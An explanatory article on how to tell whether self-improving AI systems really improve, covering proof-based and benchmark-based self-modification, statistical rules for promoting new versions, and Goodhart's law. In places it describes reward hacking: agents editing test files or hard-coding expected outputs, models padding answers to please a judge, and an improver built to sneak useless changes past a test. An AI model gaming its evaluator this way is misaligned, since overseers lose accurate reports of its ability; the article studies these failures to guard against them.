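# Measuring whether AI systems really improve: evaluation as a condition for recursive self-improvement

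## What is recursive self-improvement, and where does measurement enter it?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which improvements to an AI system make it better at producing further improvements. The idea dates from the late 1950s and remained mostly theory for decades. Researchers have since built small working versions, in which a language model rewrites the program around it or helps produce its own training data. In every version, someone or something has to judge after each change whether the new system is better than the old one. If these judgments are poor, the process can accumulate changes that do nothing, or do harm, while its scores go up.

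The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", after which an "explosion" would clearly occur. Good (1962) came closer to the present meaning by suggesting that, since a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, its builders could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The best-known statement is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), quoted in a collection at organism.earth. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence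 explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

The argument depends on the assumption that whoever designs the next machine can recognise a better design. That may be a harmless assumption for an ultraintelligent designer, but it was a problem from the start for the much weaker systems that people actually built. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as code that it could generate, modify and test, but a person supplied much of the judgement about which changes were good. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the program's practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted its outputs and pruned the unproductive rules by hand.

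Today "recursive self-improvement" mostly refers to agents, which are language models that work in a loop of observing and acting until they finish a task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word "harness" for everything around the model that turns it into an agent: prompts, tool definitions, memory and control code. A harness is ordinary text and code, so an agent can read and edit its own. Other systems modify training data or the code that trains a model. Use of the term is growing fast. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found 173 preprints up to 17 October 2026 with the phrase or a close variant in the title or abstract, 106 of which had appeared since the start of September.

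### Three things under one name

The least ambitious process called self-improvement is correcting a single answer. A model drafts a solution, criticises the draft and revises it, as in the 2023 method Self-Refine. The system itself is unchanged when it starts the next task. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish this from improving the agent by asking which object changes, so a better patch or essay does not count as a better agent, even if somebody saves it.

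A lasting change alters something that later tasks will use, such as the model's weights, prompts, memory or harness code. In the training method STaR, for example, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on it. Such gains can accumulate over many rounds, but the improvement is not recursive if the procedure that produces them stays as its human designers wrote it.

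Recursion requires a change in the improver, the part of the system (or the procedure) that proposes changes. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

X(k+1) = I(k)[ X(k); Φ(k) ]

where X(k) is version k of the thing under improvement, Φ(k) is the feedback on it and I(k) is the improver. The version number on I carries the whole distinction. If I is the same in every round, the equation describes repeated optimisation, which can be very useful. The process is recursive only if later versions of I are better than earlier ones at producing gains. Permission to edit the improver does not settle that, since, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out, an editable improver is not necessarily a more effective one.

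Liu and colleagues count evaluation and selection as part of the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat them as separate from the improver, which is more helpful for questions of measurement because it lets us ask whether the evaluator scores the improver's proposals correctly. The evaluator is whatever scores a candidate version, such as a test suite, a benchmark, a person or another model. The improvement loop is the repeated cycle of proposing a change, scoring it, and keeping or rejecting it.

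Some systems also rewrite the evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu divide the field by whether a system can do this. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system may also change the criteria for improvement, with no fixed external standard. A rising score is then hard to interpret, because the criteria may have changed between rounds.

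### Requiring a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the first strict answer to the question "is this change better?": make the change only after proving that it is. His Gödel machine, a theoretical design, runs two programs side by side. A solver deals with the outside world. A searcher looks for useful rewrites of any part of the software, including the searcher itself. The measure of usefulness is expected utility, which in the standard case is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

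u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here, s is the machine's internal state, which includes its software, and Env is the state of its environment. The r terms are the rewards at each time step from now (t) until the end of the machine's life (T), and E averages over the ways the environment might behave.

The machine starts with axioms that describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, what resources each computation uses, which inputs count as reward, what its designers know about the environment, and the machine's own initial program. The searcher uses these axioms to generate pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof that executing the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine executes the rewrite.

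In that theorem, leaving the software as it is means letting it continue to search, and it might find a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better must therefore show that switching also beats waiting. This is why Schmidhuber could show that any rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, given the machine's axioms and utility function. The evaluator in this design is a proof checker, so a rewrite cannot pass by luck.

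The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that it cannot prove, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many provable ones too. Schmidhuber played down this limitation, arguing that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's value exists. His argument seems hasty, because engineers routinely accept changes without proof after trying them out.

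The scheme is hard to apply because, to prove that a rewrite raises expected reward, the machine needs axioms that specify how its environment will respond. Nobody knows how to write those for, say, a large software project and its users. Uncertainty alone is not the obstacle, since expected utility already averages over what might happen. Language models add a further difficulty, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and no available theory can predict from those numbers whether a new instruction will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that runs tests. Depending on the model's training and the task, the tool may help a coding agent in one set-up and confuse it in another, even though one would expect it to help.

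Ten years after Schmidhuber's first version of the Gödel machine, a full implementation was still unfinished. Bas Steunebrink, who was working on one in Schmidhuber's group, said in an interview that he was not too optimistic about programming such a machine, running it and sitting back (Muehlhauser 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*). He thought growing systems might need occasional tests, as children do at school.

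### Testing instead of proving: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept Schmidhuber's aim but replaced the proof with benchmark results. Their Darwin Gödel Machine creates new coding agents from earlier ones. Each agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, called the harness. The model's weights never change, so all the improvement happens in the harness. The first agent had one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing a file or overwriting it whole. The researchers ran the system separately on two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench tasks involve fixing issues in existing Python repositories. Polyglot tasks span several programming languages and mostly involve writing a solution from scratch in a single file. Each run produced one new agent per round for 80 rounds.

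The loop begins with an archive that holds only the first agent. In every round the system draws a parent from the archive at random, with the odds in proportion to a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The score is the fraction of benchmark tasks that the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. With four such children, its weight falls to 0.1. A childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks gets about 0.05. The formula favours strong agents with few descendants but still gives weak ones a chance of being selected. Only an agent with a perfect score cannot be selected.

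The self-edit begins when a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the parent's work on a benchmark task and proposes one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a software team. The parent then implements the request in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. On SWE-bench, o1 was also given the official tests for the task, which made it possible to hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

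The child then takes the benchmark in stages, because testing is expensive. The first ten tasks check that it can still edit a codebase at all. If it passes, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to a set of 200. Zhang and colleagues estimated that testing on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, and that a whole run, which took two weeks, cost about $22,000.

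A child agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. The score affects which agents become parents and, at the end, which agent counts as the best. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the eventual winner fell below its parent's score at rounds 4 and 56, and a loop that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded it.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent, and its Polyglot score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The successful changes were sensible ones, such as viewing and editing parts of a file, or making several attempts and having another model pick the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with one component removed. When the original agent made all the edits, so that the improver stayed fixed, the scores reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. Without the archive, they reached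 only 23.0% and 14.0%. These figures are out of date, because newer models have long since overtaken the ones used.

Each agent in this system is tested on a benchmark and then modified by its own edits to produce the next round, so one score is used to measure both coding ability and the ability to self-modify. Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that better results on coding benchmarks indicate a better ability to self-modify. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, find the same assumption in other coding agents that edit themselves. The assumption is plausible, since editing one's own code is a coding task, but it needs separate evidence. The system also could not change its archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that make the modification procedure itself editable.

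### True performance, development score and audit

The Polyglot figures of 14.0% and 38.0% come from the 50-task subset that guided the search. Zhang and colleagues later ran the first and best agents on the full benchmark and got 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on tasks the search had never used was probably smaller still.

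A system's true performance is its expected score across all the tasks a claim covers, and nobody observes it directly. The development score is the score the self-improvement loop uses to choose which changes to keep. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write it as true performance plus an error. An audit is an evaluation whose tasks and grader were not used to choose the changes. Its score also contains an error, but the loop could not select for it.

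Suppose an agent and a candidate to replace it would each solve 40% of all tasks of some kind. On a development set of 50 tasks, the old agent happens to solve 19 (38%) and the candidate 23 (46%), so the loop promotes the candidate to replace the old agent and records a gain of 8 points. In an audit on 1,000 fresh tasks, the old agent solves 402 (40.2%) and the candidate 397 (39.7%). The promotion was false because true performance did not rise, and without the audit nobody would have had a reason to suspect it.

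Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for an audit to use fresh tasks, and they count a task as used even if it only helped someone pick a setting or decide which saved version of a model to keep. They also ask for a grader that does not share the development evaluator's systematic errors. If a model that favors long answers scores both the development set and the audit, new tasks will not expose that bias.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, the tests across benchmarks come closest to this standard. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which wasn't used in its development. That is about double the initial agent's 14.2% and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker, with the Polyglot agent scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20.0%. Some of the improvement was clearly real, but its size depended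 a good deal on the benchmark.

Anyone running a self-improvement loop has to account for chance, which gives equally good systems different scores, and for flawed measures, which can reward something other than the ability the developer wanted. A general system must also be good in many domains, and a change may help in one and hurt in another. The developer then needs some way to weigh the two effects to judge whether the system is better.

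## How can a higher score be told apart from luck?

How far chance can move a benchmark score depends mainly on the number of tasks. If an agent would solve 40% of all tasks of some kind, its score has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points on 50 random tasks and about 1.5 points on 1,000. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many tasks.

Running the old and new versions on the same tasks also helps. Only tasks that one version solves and the other fails help show which is better. Suppose two versions each solve about 80% of tasks. If each runs on its own 2,000 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If both run on the same 2,000 tasks and disagree on 5% of them, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points.

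Even with this precaution, an improvement loop can promote changes that scored higher only by luck, because it makes hundreds of comparisons and builds on the winners. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces these false promotions to three statistical sources: picking the best of several candidates with noisy scores, testing in many rounds, and proposing new candidates based on earlier results on the same test set.

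### Picking winners and testing often

The highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate that was lucky, an effect known as the winner's curse. Among eight equally good candidates with independent errors, the top score overstates true performance by 1.4 standard deviations on average. For example, in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of an image classifier with different learning rates and picked the one with the best development score, which was 0.43 points above its parent's. On 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images, the same copy scored 0.02 points below the parent.

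Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a test wrongly passes 5% of useless candidates and 20 useless candidates take it independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out what these effects do to a loop in which no proposal is better than the original system. In this "null loop", every system has the same true performance, and each score adds an independent random error from the same distribution. The loop accepts a proposal whenever it beats the current version's score, so each acceptance sets a new record. The first proposal beats the original with probability 1/2. The second has the highest of three scores with probability 1/3, and so on down to 1/100 for the 99th. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

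1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final system has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, its reported gain over the original averages 2.51 standard deviations of the noise. On a 50-task test with 7-point noise, that would be an apparent gain of about 17 points, while the gain in an audit would average zero. About half of the acceptances come in the first ten proposals, so the score rises quickly and then flattens, much as it would if the loop were finding real improvements and running out of them.

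The null loop is a reference point for real loops, not an upper or lower limit. Real candidates share test tasks and most of their code, so their errors are correlated. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the null loop would accept nothing. Chen, Zhu and Zheng suggest measuring the effect directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Any gain in its development score is then spurious.

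### Why the usual correction breaks down

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple testing by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A loop with 200 rounds and eight candidates per round makes up to 1,600 comparisons. If it tests each at a level of 0.05/1,600, or about 3 in 100,000, the chance of any false promotion is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the tests are correlated, and it accounts for both picking the best of eight candidates and repeating the process for 200 rounds.

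The correction works only if each test would be valid on its own, which requires that nobody used the test set to design the candidate. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that this condition fails when people use earlier results from the same data to choose what to test next.

A Bonferroni correction can fail badly in extreme cases. Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes/no questions, and an improver submits 200 rules that each answer at random. Every rule has a true accuracy of 50% but scores slightly above or below that. The improver reverses the rules that scored under 50% and combines all 200 by majority vote. The combined rule would still get 50% on new questions, but it would get about 64% on the old ones, because each rule in it now gets slightly more than half of those particular questions right. A Bonferroni correction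 for 201 tests would require a score of about 55.5%, so the combined rule would pass easily.

An improver that sees its scores after every edit can overfit to the test tasks without any intention to cheat. It keeps the edits that happened to suit those tasks, combines them and proposes more like them. Adjusting for the number of tests does not correct for this, because later candidates are built partly from edits that scored well by chance.

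### Revealing less about the test set

The obvious solution is to use new test tasks every time, but good tasks are expensive. Dwork and colleagues instead limited what an analyst can learn from a holdout set, which is data set aside for checking results. In their Thresholdout method, the analyst has free access to the training data but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout set, the algorithm confirms the match and reveals nothing more. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with calibrated noise added. The number of safe queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the analyst does not overfit too often.

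Dwork and colleagues also gave an argument based on counting. If an improver has received k yes-or-no answers from the test set, there are at most 2^k possible sequences of answers. Each sequence determines the improver's next candidate without another look at the test set, so an ordinary test of that candidate is valid. A correction that covers all 2^k sequences therefore remains valid whichever one occurs.

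Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, applied similar thinking to machine learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and watch a public leaderboard. Their algorithm gives a team a new score only when an entry beats the team's previous best by a large enough margin. They proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when every entry depends on earlier feedback. The algorithm also worked well on real submissions from the competition site Kaggle.

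### Promotion rules for self-improving agents

Recent methods for agents run a statistical test before promoting a new version. They limit different errors, and the choice of error matters a good deal over a long run.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) limits the chance of wrongly promoting a candidate, separately for each candidate, with a test that works like a bet. The stake starts at 1 and changes only on tasks where the candidate and the current version get different results. Each win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each loss halves it. The loop promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the loop checks it. The loop can therefore check after every task and stop testing as soon as the stake reaches 20.

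ZayxShawn tested this on small language models that were editing their own prompts, with 40 development tasks and a separate audit set of 120. In one experiment where no large real gain was available, greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score, made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72–100% of them were false according to the audit. PACE made fewer than one per run. A change with no effect also counted as false, so false promotions were not always harmful. The largest model lost nothing despite a 100% false rate, while the smallest lost 4.9 points. The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so 200 useless candidates could produce up to ten false promotions on average. The limit also does not cover candidates that the improver designed in response to earlier results on the same tasks.

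Wu and colleagues limit the chance of even one false promotion in a whole run. One version of their method, SGM, gives attempt number k an error level of 0.05/(k(k+1)). These levels add up to no more than 5% however long the run lasts. Each test needs fresh confirmation data, drawn after the candidate is final.

This protection can require many more evaluations. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs of a numerical problem where they knew the true value of every change. When a quick check on eight tasks decided each promotion, 76.5% of the runs contained a false promotion. SGM made no false promotions and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test of each candidate also made no false promotions in this simulation, with slightly fewer evaluations than SGM. Strict significance levels also reject real gains. In another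 simulation, the chance of accepting a modest real improvement was 29% at the 5% level and under 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) uses a more lenient target. Its method, TRUST, limits the expected share of promotions that are bad, so a run with many good promotions can include an occasional bad one. In tests with two language models on three benchmarks, an average of 45.6% of promotions under greedy acceptance failed to improve held-out scores, compared with 2.8% under TRUST. Of two gates based on SGM, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three updates across all the runs.

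TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it allowed up to 30% of promotions to lose at least 10 points, and it did not count smaller losses. TRUST handles reused test tasks by assuming a limit on how much reuse can inflate a score. The user must supply that limit, and Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate it from data.

### How REUSE works

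Sun and colleagues designed REUSE to control all three sources of false promotions while the loop uses the same evaluation set in every round. REUSE compares each candidate with the current system on the same tasks. It withholds the scores from the improver and reports only which candidate it promoted, if any.

For tasks with pass/fail results, REUSE uses a paired sign test. Let M be the number of tasks on which the two versions disagree, and n₊ the number of these that the candidate wins. If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with probability at most one half. The p-value is the chance of getting at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate is better.

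The p-value that counts as small enough depends on the history of the run. Suppose the loop has reached round t after p promotions, with K candidates per round. There are C(t−1, p) ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories. Because the improver learns only the promotion decisions, each history fully determines the candidates that it would propose next, given its development data and random choices. REUSE then gives each comparison an error budget of

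δ = α · w · v / [ C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

Here α is the error allowed for the whole run, w = 1/(t(t+1)) and v = 1/((p+1)(p+2)). The weights w and v divide α across any number of rounds and promotions, and each set of weights sums to 1. The extra factor of K accounts for the choice among the current candidates. The sum of δ over every comparison that could arise under every history is at most α.

This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run raises true performance. The sign test uses half of each δ, and a lower bound on the size of the gain uses the other half. Adding up these lower bounds gives a certified minimum for total progress.

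The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the evaluation tasks must be a random sample of the tasks the claim is about, independent of the starting system and everything else that shapes the search. Second, the evaluation set must influence the search only through the promotion decisions. The independence requirement may be hard to meet with a public benchmark, since a language model may have seen the tasks in training. A benchmark of popular software repositories is also not a random sample of all software work.

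Hiding the scores would not be enough without the correction for possible histories, because the decisions also reveal information about the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues construct an improver that attaches a small, useless change to each real improvement. It sizes the real improvement so that the candidate passes only if the useless change happens to raise the score on the evaluation set. After enough promotions, it combines the useless changes into a candidate that passes the test with no real improvement. They prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the threshold must rise with the number of promotions to prevent this.

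### How large a gain can REUSE detect?

The price of this protection is that small improvements fail the test. If the two versions disagree on a fraction d of tasks and the evaluation set has n tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√( 2 · d · ln(2/δ) / n )

If α = 0.05, K = 8, and the loop is in round 10 after two promotions, there are C(9, 2) = 36 ways to place the promotions and 8² = 64 ways to choose the promoted candidates. Multiplying by the eight current candidates gives 18,432 possible comparisons. The weights are w = 1/110 and v = 1/12, so δ is about 2 in a billion. If the versions disagree on 5% of tasks, the smallest reliably detectable gain is about 3.2 percentage points with 2,000 tasks and 1.4 with 10,000.

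With 2,000 tasks, there would be about 100 disagreements, and the candidate would have to win at least 80 of them. An ordinary 5% test would require 59. The threshold is only moderately higher, even though the error level δ is about 25 million times stricter, because the required gain grows with the square root of log(1/δ).

The smallest detectable gain grows as the run goes on. With 2,000 tasks and the same disagreement rate, it is about 1.9 points in the first round and 5.1 points in round 200 after five promotions. If a mature system's remaining improvements are worth half a point each, its developers would need a far larger evaluation set or would have to bundle many changes into one candidate.

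### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land from features such as elevation and soil. In each of 200 rounds, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine learning classifier, such as different settings or input features. They ran each promotion rule 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They estimated true performance on 50,000 other examples that no rule could use, and called a promotion false if it did not improve performance on those examples.

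Five of the rules in the comparison promote the candidate with the largest positive gain on the evaluation set. Best-of-K always edits the current system. The other four copy how earlier systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), either pick a version to edit or show past results to the improver. Two more rules use statistical tests. The PACE-style rule tests each candidate at the 5% level, and the Bonferroni-style rule divides that 5% by the 1,600 possible comparisons. Gains in the table are percentage points of accuracy over the starting classifier, and false promotions are totals over 30 runs.

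| Rule | True gain (2,000) | Promotions per run (2,000) | False promotions (2,000) | True gain (10,000) | Promotions per run (10,000) | False promotions (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| SICA-style | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 12.5 | 62 |
| DGM-style | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 7.2 | 18 |
| Elite | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 6.85 | 13.7 | 59 |
| Niche-elite | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 6.37 | 12.4 | 44 |
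| PACE-style | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, 75 of best-of-K's 390 promotions (19%) were false, compared with none of REUSE's 97. Yet both methods ended about 7 points above the starting classifier. Best-of-K's worst false promotion lowered the score by 0.89 points, and later real gains made up for such losses. The evaluation set overstated best-of-K's final gain by only 0.43 points. Greedy acceptance also did fairly well in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, with an average final gain of 23.6 points, compared with 24.8 for TRUST. It beat TRUST in two of the six combinations of model and benchmark.

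REUSE's strong result also depended on plenty of development data. Its improver could compare drafts on 20,000 examples separate from the evaluation set, and it submitted a draft for evaluation only after a clear gain on those examples. In a follow-up with 2,000 evaluation examples, it used the evaluation set only 4.3 times per run. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. This version also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it promoted only one candidate per run, compared with 3.2 for the main version. A developer with a few hundred tasks in total could not expect to avoid false promotions as reliably while making as much progress.

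Sun and colleagues checked whether the final test had any effect by cutting the development set to 500 examples and loosening the screening. In ten runs with 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no true gain and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Without the final test, the loop made six false promotions, though the average final gain was similar.

The experiment is weaker evidence about adaptive reuse than about the other two sources of error. The Bonferroni-style rule, which does not correct for adaptive reuse, also made no false promotions, though it rejected too many real gains with the smaller evaluation set. REUSE's guarantee covers adaptive improvers that could defeat a Bonferroni correction, but the improver in this experiment apparently was not one of them.

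In ten further runs with 2,000 examples, REUSE certified an average gain of at least 0.74 points, far below the estimated true gain of 6.4. All of these results come from one classification task with a fixed improver. Sun and colleagues suggest trying coding agents and the later stages of language model training next.

### Why do reused benchmarks often hold up?

Adaptive reuse has not made the best-known machine learning benchmarks useless, though in theory it could have done so years ago. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. Models scored lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final results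 on separate data in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Several explanations can all be true at once. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than submissions. Tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit than yes/no tests. Bertran and colleagues propose that successful strategies can be described in a few words, which leaves no room for the details of a particular test set.

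One test used research agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, on eight machine learning tasks. One agent searched for a good model, guided by its scores on a validation set, which served as the development set. Another agent compressed the first agent's strategy into at most 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from this message and the training data, without access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases, its result was within 5% of the original or better.

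Bertran and colleagues then used a variant of Blum and Hardt's method, telling the searching agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, this agent did as well as or slightly better than one that saw full scores. The result is encouraging for methods like REUSE because it suggests that an improver may lose little when it cannot see exact scores.

The theoretical bound for short messages is much looser than the experimental results because it counts every possible message of the permitted length, including nonsense. With 5,000 validation examples and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token message allows a gap of almost 20 points between the validation score and true performance. The bound for yes-or-no feedback is tighter. With the same number of examples, up to 50 submissions and seven improvements, the possible gap is about 2.4 points at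 the first improvement and 4.7 at the last.

The same agents could also overfit. Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation performance by any means and gave them direct access to the validation examples. The agents then trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. In all 38 cases, fresh agents with 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the advantage. They also fell short in 6 of the other 64, so failure to reproduce a result from a short description is a useful but imperfect warning sign.

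This evidence is reassuring mainly for large tests and ordinary research. The validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 examples, whereas loops that improve agents often use a few dozen or a few hundred tasks because each one is expensive to run. Large gains, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's on Polyglot, can remain clear despite a good deal of error in the scores. The risk of mistaking luck for improvement is greatest late in a run, when the remaining gains are small and most proposals do not help.

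## What goes wrong when a system optimises a flawed measure?

More test tasks reduce the role of luck, but they do not help if the test rewards the wrong thing. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An improvement loop makes its evaluator a target because it keeps whatever raises the score. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers and found that every kind of self-improvement they covered depended on how reliable the evaluator was.

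Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that does not serve the test's purpose. Some cases look like deliberate sabotage of the grader, but a system can also exploit an evaluator's mistakes simply by doing what scores well.

### How a measure and its goal come apart

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Three of them would persist on a test with unlimited tasks. The exception is the regressional variant, which is the selection of lucky scores.

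In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Suppose longer answers tend to be better in the data that trains a model judge. The judge learns to reward length, so a system that optimises the judge's score pads its answers until they are far longer than any in that data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example and mention seeing optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

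Causal Goodhart arises when a measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses the example of unit tests, which are small checks on parts of a program. Programs with many unit tests tend to be more reliable, largely because careful developers write both good code and tests. A language model told to add tests can write ones that pass without making the code any more reliable.

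In adversarial Goodhart, an agent games the measure. In 2022, Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to do this, but expected that later ones might manage it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a benchmark to observe this behaviour. It sets programming problems in an environment where an agent can easily copy the expected outputs into its program or edit the test files.

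The variants need different fixes. Adding very long answers to the training data can correct a judge that overrates length. More data on existing software, however, would not make the number of unit tests a cause of careful work. Neither kind of added data would prevent an agent with access to the grader from editing it.

### When more optimisation means less reward

Gao and colleagues ran the classic experiment on how optimising a flawed score affects the true goal. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting real human preferences throughout the experiment would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a substitute for the human. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the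 results. Finally, they optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

In the simplest method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √( ln n − (n − 1)/n )

R is the average gold score of the chosen answers, with the average for a single random answer set to zero. The distance d is how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones. It is calculated as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, d depends only on n and grows slowly, from about 1.2 at n = 10 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000.

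The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The gain peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β), and falls to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers per prompt, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000.

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results well for values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to score well, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d). Larger proxies had a smaller β and could be optimised further before the gold score fell. With a larger answering model, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

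Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. Ordinary noise would not explain it. If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score on average, though by less than the proxy score rose. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. When the errors have a long tail, heavy optimisation can damage the goal instead of just ceasing to help. An evaluator that is slightly wrong about everything may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is usually right but occasionally very wrong.

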